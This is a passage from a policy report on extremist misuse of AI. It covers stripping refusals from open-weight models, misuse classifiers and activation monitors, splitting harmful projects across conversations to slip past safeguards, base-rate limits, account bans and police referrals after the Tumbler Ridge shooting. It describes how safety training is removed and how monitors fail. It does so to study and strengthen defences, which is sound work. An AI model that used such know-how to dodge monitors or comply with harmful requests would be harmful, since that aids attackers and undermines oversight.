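The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subject, and it was hard to restore. They withstood further training on 300 million fragments of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied along with the question, for example through a search tool. The tests also used fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, and answering such questions is very different from helping someone through a project.

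This approach suits specialised knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. It might work for some explosives as well as for biology, though O'Brien and colleagues didn't test that. It would do little about small-unit tactics, travel or the repair of ordinary guns, because too much history, journalism and fiction covers them.

Developers can also try to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of alterations while leaving the model useful. One defended model, released by another team, scored only about 18 per cent on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the original. Some defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. In the best case, the harmfulness score after the attack was 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence.

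That helps little in practice, because one skilled person can make the alteration and publish the result for everyone else. A defence therefore has to stop the most capable attacker rather than the average one.

### Hosting sites and tests before release

Sites that host models can remove altered versions or make them harder to find. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face and found that the site had flagged only 16.5 per cent of them as breaking its content policy. The flag was a label on the model's page warning that the model was not for all audiences.

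Taking down the original model hardly reduces the supply once other people have repackaged it. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies that 10a Labs counted, so acting against a few big redistributors would achieve more than pursuing hundreds of individual producers. But one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, and copies of that account's models are still in circulation.

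When only one site bans a type of model, users can move the models to another site, as they did with image models used for sexual abuse. After the site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. When a reporter sent Hugging Face links to such models, it removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

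Hosting rules may still reduce casual use. 10a Labs found that the number of applications built on altered models rose when the models became easier to install, not when more of them appeared. If convenience increases use, making the models less convenient should help, though probably not with people who are planning an attack. Companies that run models on their servers can at least identify their customers, and Hadley wants these companies to have duties too, including checks on customers who use altered models at scale.

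Testing before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model. Hadley proposes that developers try to remove their own model's refusals and publish the results. He says he knows of no major open-weight release that included such a test. The result is fairly predictable, though, since all 21 models in *TamperBench* failed. It would be more useful to test what the altered model can do, and whether it can do more than the models people can already download.

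British and American government testers published an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before the company released the model's parameters. They examined the hosted version's ability to carry out cyberattacks and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks. They didn't report how much an altered copy would help a terrorist. Heath found that neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor the testing programme of Britain's AI Security Institute names terrorism as a separate risk, so a model could pass through both without anyone examining that risk.

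### What could work for propaganda

These remedies suit propaganda less than any other extremist use of AI. Writing a recruitment post requires no rare knowledge, and it draws on the same skills a model uses to write an advertisement, a sermon or a campaign speech. No developer could filter out those skills and still have a usable product.

Leaving hateful texts out of the training data doesn't solve this either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that they weren't consistently harder to alter than unfiltered ones. Other researchers had found that such models were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model has to be able to recognize harmful text to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests.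 If they are right, filtering probably won't prevent a model from producing propaganda, which depends more on tendencies than on precise knowledge.

Better refusal training could reduce misuse by people who don't alter the model. In *Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, gave open-weight models scores from 57 to 84 out of 100 for their handling of antisemitic requests. None refused a request based on a well-known conspiracy theory. The range of scores suggests that the weaker developers could improve a good deal by doing what the better ones already do. The results also mean that someone who wants antisemitic propaganda may not need an altered model.

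Hosting sites could remove a model that someone has trained on a terrorist group's publications and advertised as such. They would have much more trouble with a general model altered for writing fiction, which might produce equally good propaganda. Withholding new models makes little sense as a way to prevent propaganda because the ones already in circulation write well enough to produce it.

When developers cannot see how their models are used, much of the detection falls to the platforms where propaganda appears. These platforms can check uploads against GIFCT's shared database of digital fingerprints, but Heath warns that synthetic media can evade it. If a group generates a new version of a poster for each post, fewer of its uploads will match the database.

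### The argument over open release

Researchers need open-weight models to study safeguards in detail. The *TamperBench* experiments required access to the models' parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so others could examine them. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the *TamperBench* researchers, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

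Open release also lets smaller companies compete without paying to train a large model, and makes customers less dependent on a few developers' prices and rules. A hospital can process patients' records without sending them elsewhere. Countries that will never train a leading model can run one under their own laws. Counter-extremism groups could also examine sensitive material on their own computers and adapt a model that would otherwise refuse to discuss it.

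Tech Against Terrorism accepts much of this. "We are not arguing for a ban on open models," Hadley said at the benchmark's launch, and he called for action on how models are distributed and evaluated. In *Guardrails Under Test* he describes open-weight models as among the most valuable developments in the field. But he says that when a model is highly capable and its safeguards can be removed, the right response may be "a controlled release or none". Nobody has yet shown publicly that refusals can survive a determined attempt to remove them, so this could apply to every highly capable open-weight model. He might therefore support a ban on open release of the strongest models, depending on where he would set the threshold for capability.

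A ban on publishing open-weight models in one country would have limited reach. Among the altered models and related files that 10a Labs found, the share of Chinese origin rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to roughly half from the spring of 2025. If American and European developers stopped publishing, people could alter Chinese models instead, and every model already downloaded would still work. The case for holding back a particular model is strongest when it would give attackers something that no existing open-weight model can, as might happen with biological weapons. The case is weaker for manifestos and recruitment videos, which existing open-weight models can already help produce.

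## Detecting misuse in conversations and accounts

A developer can keep looking for misuse on its own servers after release. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the company's automated tools for this: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known ones. The company also accepts reports from users and outsiders.

### Classifiers and reasoning models

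A classifier typically scores each message for how likely it is to break a particular rule. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system acts on any message that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless messages.

Blocking classifiers stop or change a reply while the user waits, so they have to be fast and can judge only what the user has written so far. Flagging classifiers mark the conversation for a closer look and let it continue. They can take longer and consider more context, but the user may already have the answer by the time anyone reads the flag. If a classifier wrongly blocks a student's question, the student loses an answer and knows it at once. The student usually doesn't notice a wrong flag, although a stranger may read the conversation because of it.

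Blocking makes the most sense when a single answer could do great harm and few people have a good reason to want it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions new classifiers that detect and block traffic about high-yield explosives and weapons development. Propaganda is a poor candidate for blocking, because one more poster does little damage and journalists and moderators routinely handle such material.

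Reasoning models can check a whole conversation against a written policy and distinguish a threat from a joke or part of a story. They are slower and more expensive to run than small classifiers, so a developer might screen everything with a small classifier and use a reasoning model only on what it flags. OpenAI lists both tools but doesn't explain how it divides the work between them.

Another way to cut the cost is to monitor the model's internal calculations. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the numbers a model computes as it processes each fragment of text. With its threshold set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions, the classifier caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in a test on hacking, compared with 72.7 per cent for a large language model that read the text itself.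 It slowed the model's output by only 0.6 per cent, though it needed an extra processor. The method might do less well against violent extremists, because planning an attack often doesn't leave the kind of distinctive code and commands that hacking often does.

A monitor can also flag misuse too early or too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and AI agents. They checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. The best set-ups were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones overall, but every set-up was poor at finding where the harm began when the user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. A flag raised after the task is complete comes too late to block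 it, but may still help a human reviewer, because someone planning an attack often needs days or weeks after the conversation to carry it out.

Coded language and less common languages weaken all these systems, as they weaken refusal training. The developer may not know how often a classifier fails in a less common language, because measuring that requires people who can correctly label conversations in that language. Machine translation helps somewhat. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes investigators using it to follow a job scam whose messages were in languages including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. That doesn't show that a classifier would have flagged an extremist writing in Kinyarwanda. A literal translation can also remove the second meaning that makes a phrase suspicious.

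Fiction and research cause false positives. A novelist may describe a massacre in detail, and a researcher may paste in a whole manifesto and ask what its author intended. Someone planning an attack, however, may ask about train times. A classifier that scores messages for violent content will score the novelist higher than the attacker, so any threshold low enough to flag the attacker will also flag the novelist.

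### Known files and blocklists

Hash-matching finds copies of material that someone has already identified. A program turns each file into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the codes of known files. With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different code. Other kinds tolerate small changes, such as resizing, but occasionally match two unrelated images.

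Suppose a user uploads a well-known recruitment poster and asks a chatbot to translate it. Matching the image against known material would identify the poster in a fraction of a second, whatever its language, but would not show why the user wants the translation.

File matching finds known propaganda, but newly generated text and images have no earlier copy to match. Because chatbots mainly produce new material, matching covers less of the problem for their developers than for video sites. It also isn't clear how far developers use it against extremist material. Anthropic describes it only for images of child sexual abuse, and OpenAI doesn't name the kinds of file it checks.

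A blocklist is a list of words, phrases, web addresses or other items that trigger a flag or a block. It costs little to run, and reviewers can easily see what triggered a match. But a list of banned groups' names will match thousands of news articles and school essays, and it will miss a new group until someone adds it. A match is therefore more useful as one signal among several than as a reason to act.

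### Reports from users and outsiders

Anyone who sees a threat on social media can report it. The user is normally the only person who reads a chatbot conversation, and is unlikely to report themselves. Reports have to come from other people who see part of the conversation, such as a relative who notices the screen, someone who receives a shared chat, or police officers who have seized a phone.

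A report about a user can contain facts that automated systems can't find in the chat, such as a recent threat by the user against a colleague. But it can also be wrong or malicious. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process, for instance by sending manifestly unfounded notices. The developer also has to find the right account before it can check the report, and a screenshot of a chatbot's answer may not show which account it came from.

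Outside tips can also come from other companies, governments and researchers. They usually arrive after something has surfaced elsewhere, such as a post or an arrest. At that point a developer can still shut down the source of propaganda, but it may be too late to stop an attack.

### Patterns across conversations

Checks on single messages or conversations miss an intention that emerges only over weeks. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured the effect of spreading a project over several conversations. They gave nine models two harmful projects, one to make a weapon and one to steal passwords. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time when all the tasks came in a single request, 26 per cent when the same tasks were spread over several messages in one conversation, and 37.4 per cent when they were spread over separate conversations. For two of the models, separating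 the tasks made no meaningful difference.

Anthropic found something similar in real use, when an Iranian user was developing software to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller sessions.

Isak and Dressman's proposed detector keeps a checklist for each user. Experts first list the components that a harmful project needs, and the system ticks a component whenever a conversation supplies it. Ticks never expire, and the system flags the user once a chosen share of the list is ticked. Harmless conversations add no ticks, so they can't hide the harmful ones. Another detector, which compressed each user's history, did worse when a few harmful conversations were mixed with many harmless ones. Anthropic's method of summarising interactions and then analysing the summaries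 could have the same weakness if a summary omits a detail that becomes important later, though Isak and Dressman did not test Anthropic's system.

A checklist suits a project with definite parts, such as building a device. It would be much less useful for detecting Boko Haram's questions about how many men to send on a raid or how to repair a captured gun, because raids have no standard parts list. Ticks on the checklist also never expire, so a chemistry teacher who has used a chatbot for ten years could collect many of them. Isak and Dressman followed each user through a single account, so their detector would not connect a user's activity across several accounts.

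The checklist records what people have obtained, but someone moving towards violence may obtain nothing forbidden for weeks. Growing anger, repeated attention to one person or place, and a shift from ideas to practical arrangements might be more telling. OpenAI tells its reviewers to consider behaviour over time. However, many people grow angrier for a month and then calm down, and for most of that month their conversations could look much like an attacker's.

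Anthropic also looks for activity that is unusual for an account, such as a sudden spike in use. This can expose an automated operation that sends thousands of requests, but it could miss a lone attacker who uses a chatbot no more than an ordinary student does.

### Human review and bans

OpenAI's reviewers have to judge whether a flagged user broke the rules and whether that person might commit violence. The two judgments can differ. A teenager who asks for a bomb recipe on a dare has broken the rules but may not be dangerous. A man who describes his hatred of his neighbours every night, but never asks for anything forbidden, may be dangerous without having broken any rule.

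Human review handles sarcasm, fictional plots and context better than a blocklist does. But a reviewer who doesn't know the language or the local conflict may miss a threat or see one where there is none. A reviewer who has dismissed 500 harmless flags in a row may also dismiss the next one too quickly. A developer can measure this by adding test cases to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

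Review can lead to a warning, a limit on certain features or the loss of the account, depending on how serious the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before. In rare cases, people outside the company become involved. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes a Florida arrest report in which an automated system flagged a Claude chat, a human reviewed it, and police then became involved. Anthropic has not confirmed the case.

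Developers can ban users by mistake. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "cyber abuse" after he took software apart to study it, which is a normal part of security research. The company apologised and restored his account after 11 days. People who study violent extremists could similarly lose their accounts, since their work also looks like the misuse it is meant to prevent. Losing access to saved conversations for 11 days would be a serious setback for someone in the middle of a project.

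### Why most flags are false

Very few users are violent extremists, which limits what even an excellent detector can do. The base rate is the share of users who actually belong to the group a detector is meant to identify. The following invented figures illustrate its effect.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. A detector checks every user once. It catches 95 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

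- Planners flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Harmless users flagged: 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one in 1,050 users flagged by the detector is planning violence, even though it wrongly flags just one harmless user in a thousand. Harmless users outnumber planners a million to one, so even this low error rate produces far more false positives than true positives.

Now suppose a second check keeps 90 per cent of the flagged planners and 1 per cent of the flagged harmless users.

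- Planners remaining: 950 × 0.90 = 855
- Harmless users remaining: 1,000,000 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

After the two checks, about one in 13 of the people left is a planner, up from one in a million. But the other 12 are harmless, and the checks have missed 145 planners.

The table shows what happens when one of the figures changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Flags from the detector | Cases left after the second check | Planners among them | Planners missed |
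|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 10,855 | 855 (8%) | 145 |
| Detector catches 99% of planners | 1 million | 10,891 | 891 (8%) | 109 |
| Detector catches 80% of planners | 1 million | 10,720 | 720 (7%) | 280 |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% | 101,000 | 1,855 | 855 (46%) | 145 |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% | 10 million | 100,855 | 855 (0.8%) | 145 |
| Second check keeps 70% of planners | 1 million | 10,665 | 665 (6%) | 335 |
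| Second check keeps 0.1% of harmless users | 1 million | 1,855 | 855 (46%) | 145 |
| Only 100 users are planning violence | 1 million | 10,086 | 86 (0.8%) | 14 |

The reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on how often the checks wrongly flag harmless people, and hardly changes when the checks catch more planners. If a reviewer spent an hour on each of the 10,855 remaining cases, the work would take about seven people a year. With a false-flag rate of 1 per cent, it would take more than 60 people. If the developer had no automated second check and its staff spent five minutes on each of the million original flags, it would need about 50 people, who would read a thousand harmless cases for each real one.

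A developer can't freely choose these figures, because they depend on one another. Raising the detector's threshold might cut false flags from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, but the detector would also miss more planners. It is probably also too optimistic to assume that the second check would remove 99 per cent of the harmless users who reach it, because these users, such as novelists and researchers, are the ones who most resemble planners. The check will help most if it uses information the detector didn't, such as the rest of the conversation.

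The example also checks each user only once, whereas real systems may check every message. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a person who sends 100 harmless messages has a nearly 10 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. Among a billion such users, about 95 million would be wrongly flagged. A classifier that looks accurate on single messages can therefore be useless for deciding which accounts to investigate.

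Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rarer in real use than in a benchmark built to study it. They report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10 per cent of harmless conversations, and Alfano and colleagues allow up to 5 per cent. These limits are reasonable for comparing monitors, but a developer that flagged 5 per cent of a billion users would have 50 million people to check. To make that number manageable, it would have to raise the threshold for flagging, and the monitor would then catch a smaller share of misuse than it did in the tests.

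A developer also cannot easily find out how many planners its detector misses. In the example, the detector misses 50 people among roughly 999 million unflagged users. If staff examined 10,000 of those users at random, they would almost certainly find none of the 50. They could instead test the detector on invented conversations, or look back at the accounts of people who later carried out attacks. But invented conversations may be unrealistic, and the known attackers are few and may not be typical.

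The false positives in this example are people who aren't planning violence. Some of them may still have broken the usage policy, by praising a terrorist group or asking for something forbidden out of curiosity, and a warning or a ban may be justified. A developer has to be clear about whether it is measuring how well a system finds policy violations or how well it finds future attackers, because a system can be fairly good at the first and very bad at the second.

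### Investigations that start from an outside lead

Developers can avoid the problem of a low base rate by starting with a lead instead of searching every account. If an outside source points to an account, the chance that the account is involved in misuse is already far higher than one in a million.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company investigates misuse. Leads come from its detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts involved. They use what they learn to improve the company's classifiers and policies, and share findings where relevant. Anthropic also watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for signs of misuse.

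Investigations often uncover more than the activity that prompted them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with AI-generated social media posts. Investigators traced the posts to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and then to a much larger operation, whose operators had built a sham research institute with copied academic articles and an index that portrayed Russia favorably. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts, so OpenAI's own records covered only a small part of the scheme. In another case, a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a group of scammers in Cambodia, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Disrupts Cambodia-Based ChatGPT Scam Network*.

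To find related accounts, investigators look for details that unrelated people are unlikely to share. These may be technical or payment details, or content, such as an unpublished document that several accounts are working on. Banning the accounts together makes sense because closing one first could warn whoever runs the others.

A link between accounts doesn't prove that all their users did the same thing. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for armed drones, but eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. Accounts may also be linked only because their users belong to the same family or university department, or use the same internet café.

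This method should work well against organised propaganda, since a group has to publish its material somewhere and each new poster is a possible lead. It might also work against armed groups that have AI units like Boko Haram's, if a defector identified an account or investigators found one on a captured laptop. It is much less useful against a lone attacker who tells nobody and publishes nothing.

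The threat reports that developers publish contain very little about violent extremists. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) covers surveillance and influence operations, among other topics. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) has ten cases, including hacking, scams and deceptive job schemes, and the October 2025 report of the same name covers similar topics. All eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams, covert influence or apparent attempts to manipulate Americans. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes influence operations from China, and its October 2026 findings, described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), include Russian and Iranian ones.

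Anthropic's September 2026 report divides misuse into seven areas, and violent extremism isn't one of them. The closest case is a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) places the users in territory held by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement that the United States designated a terrorist organisation in 2025. Anthropic doesn't say that the users belonged to the movement. If they did, this is a case of violent extremism that the report classifies under another area.

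It is also an example of partial success. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the users spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. An internal investigation into suspected weapons development found them. By then they had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. They had also built a simulation tool that worked without Claude, so they could still use it after the ban.

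The lack of extremist cases doesn't mean that developers have found none or that none exist. Former Boko Haram members named both ChatGPT and Claude among the tools their factions had used. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. A company may also prefer to hand an extremist case to the police and say nothing in public. Investigators may mostly find what they are organised to look for. State propaganda and fraud involve many accounts that behave alike and leave public traces, unlike a lone attacker's conversations.

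### Banned users who return

After banning a user, a developer tries to recognise any new account the same person opens. It can compare the new account with the data it still holds on the old one, such as technical information, payment details and how the person used the service. OpenAI also limits how many accounts someone can open. According to 机器之心, the company began restricting the number of paid accounts per device or payment card in early November 2026.

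Developers can sometimes recognize accounts that belong to the same operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how the company linked accounts to a Russian influence operation it had exposed a year earlier, and banned the operation again. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to copy its models. Investigators have a great deal to compare when an operation runs for months or uses thousands of accounts in the same way, but very little when one person uses one new account.

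In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave biologists in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. Within weeks the operator was developing the service through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers continued to reach Claude through other companies. The service also used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could not keep the operator out even after investigating it in detail.

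Violent extremists have also returned using other accounts. Boko Haram's trained users switched accounts when their requests were refused, and the person who carried out the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

Linking new accounts to banned ones more readily would catch more returning users, but the low base rate is a problem here too. Suppose a million people open accounts in a day, 20 of them are banned users, and the matching system wrongly links 0.1 per cent of the rest to a banned account. Even if the system caught all 20, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless people, many of whom might share a computer, a home or a workplace with someone the developer had banned. If the developer closed every flagged account automatically, it would shut out about 50 harmless people for each returning user. If it sent the accounts to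 reviewers instead, they would have few messages to judge, and a returning user could get an answer from the model before anyone reviewed the account.

A developer also needs records of banned users to recognise them later, and it loses that ability if it deletes the records after a set time. But keeping them indefinitely means holding sensitive information about many people, including some it banned by mistake. The records don't help another developer that has never dealt with a banned user unless the two companies share them.

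## Deciding when to tell the police

Closing a violent person's account doesn't stop the violence or warn anyone in danger. A developer that bans someone over a possible attack therefore also has to decide whether to refer that person to the police. In the United States, that decision is largely the developer's own. A mass shooting in Canada has done more than any other case to change how developers make it.

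### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a teenager's ChatGPT account. The system scans for misuse, including use that may further violent activities, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Staff reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police.

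O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees looked at the account and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson PC is a law firm looking for clients among the victims' families, so it has an interest in this version of events.

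The user also had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two relatives at home and six people, five of them children, at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The user then died by suicide. The police said about 25 other people were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after the user's name became public, and gave it to the police.

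Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to a meeting on 24 February. In a letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals and would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today". She also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

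Outsiders can't tell from the letter whether the decision in June 2025 was unreasonable, because O'Leary doesn't describe what the user wrote. It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months, but they would still have needed to find something they had the legal power to act on.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI began working with outside experts on its criteria "several months" before her letter, so presumably before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, and the June account would have met them. A developer that lowers its threshold needs to recheck at least its most serious old cases, which it can do only if it still has the records.

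### What carries over to extremist groups

A lone attacker carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack. Neither O'Leary nor Turki mentions an ideological cause or a link to any group, so it may not be a case of violent extremism. But OpenAI would have faced much the same decisions if the user had supported a terrorist group. A member of a group has even less reason than a lone attacker to tell a chatbot the whole plan, because the member can discuss it with other people.

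Other parts of the case apply poorly to groups. The word "imminent" is useful for judging a teenager who might attack a school, but less useful for an armed group that raids villages every month. Such a group is always about to attack someone, yet a member's question about repairing a gun doesn't point to any particular raid. Most propaganda work would not meet OpenAI's threshold either, because a person who translates a group's slogans may never intend to hurt anyone.

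Developers can also find it hard to know whom to tell. In north-east Nigeria the nearest authority may be an army unit, and in some countries the security services torture suspects or treat peaceful opponents as terrorists. A developer that passes on a name in such places may cause the kind of harm it wants to prevent.

Banning a user can also make a referral to the police less useful. OpenAI aims to close an account immediately once it finds a serious enough violation. If the user is acting alone, this at least ends the chatbot's help. If the user belongs to a group, the police might prefer the account to stay open for a while, because a sudden ban could warn the other members and end a source of information. But the user could then keep getting help from the model, unless the developer can make sure it gives no more.

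### How OpenAI's threshold changed

OpenAI described its threshold publicly in August 2025, February 2026 and April 2026.

| Date | What leads to a referral | What OpenAI commits to |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | It "may" refer the case |
| February 2026 | An imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not discussed a target, means and timing | It "would" refer the account it banned in June 2025 |
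| April 2026 | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others, with the same flexibility | "We notify law enforcement" |

The August version comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In the same post, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The distinction makes sense, but some attackers are suicidal, as the one in Tumbler Ridge apparently was. A reviewer who treats a conversation as a self-harm case could overlook a danger to other people.

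The change from "may" to "we notify" still only describes what OpenAI does, though it sounds like a new obligation. OpenAI alone decides whether a risk is imminent and credible. ABC News reported that a group of American prosecutors complained in December 2026 that the company has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others.

Dropping the need for a target, means and timing matters more, because reviewers then have to predict what a user might do rather than check whether the messages contain details of a plan, such as a school and a date. Two careful reviewers can read the same messages and disagree about the risk, which is presumably why OpenAI brought in mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases. In April it also said that the most serious cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria.

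Robin, the invented user, asked for help with an attack without naming a place or date. A reviewer looking for a plan would probably have banned Robin without telling the police. A reviewer assessing risk could also consider how specific the request was, how Robin's messages had changed over the weeks, and whether Robin had mentioned getting a weapon. That reviewer could then make a referral without knowing where Robin meant to attack. A novelist who never mentions writing a novel might look much the same, so reviewers using the looser criterion will refer more people like Robin and also more harmless people.

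Every revision has kept the word "imminent", but it can hardly still have its ordinary meaning. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban. If OpenAI would now refer that account, either the messages contained signs of urgency that the reviewers discounted in June, or the company now refers people even when violence may be many months away. Reviewers need to know which is true, because anyone who takes "imminent" to mean "this week" will still dismiss cases that OpenAI says it wants to refer.

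### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, a little over two a day. The company says these referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it did not break the total down by country or type of threat, give an earlier figure for comparison, or say how many arrests or charges resulted.

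The total alone can't show whether the threshold is right. If 150 of the 200 people had weapons and a plan, OpenAI's judgement would look excellent, but it might be missing less obvious cases. If only five had a plan, the police may have visited the other 195 needlessly, though some people would accept that to stop five attacks. A rise in the total could come from more violence, better detection or a lower threshold. Judging the figure requires knowing what the police found and whether anyone OpenAI reviewed but did not refer later attacked someone. The company plans to publish a regular Community Safety Report from early 2027.

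OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian authorities accuse the farmer of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in detention and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

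If those dates are right, the police detained the farmer around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began. The referral may well have saved a child's life, but it can't be one of the 200. Neither example appears to involve a violent extremist.

The police can also approach the company, although OpenAI now reports urgent cases to the police far more often than it receives emergency requests from them. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests from governments and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026 it received 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

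### Anthropic's referrals

Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two cases in which Anthropic had reported a Claude user to the police, one in San Francisco and one in Florida. Other accounts bring the number for 2026 to at least seven.

In the San Francisco case, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic banned him and told the city's police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. A company spokesperson said its safeguards had worked as intended. The man told The San Francisco Standard, a local newspaper, that he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested him and prosecutors had not charged him.

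In the Florida case, an automated flag led to human review. On 26 September, a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said that she used AI like a diary. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September under a Florida law on written or electronic threats of mass shootings or terrorism, with a first hearing set for 2 November. That law covers threats sent in a way that another person may see, so a court might have to decide whether someone typing to a chatbot has sent a threat to anyone.

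Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, called the Florida woman's conversation at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August. Police records then revealed more cases. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises the Standard's reporting, describes nine reports that Anthropic made to the San Francisco police during the year about threats to its staff and offices. Five, including the August one, concerned messages to Claude or the company's support chat.

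In one of the five, a user in Oklahoma who wanted a refund wrote in June that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee found a history of violent crime and believed the threat, though the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man told the Standard that Anthropic had been right to report him, and said he still uses Claude. In another, a user threatened on 29 July to bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic told the police the next day. By then, its analyst no longer thought the threat was credible because nothing had happened.

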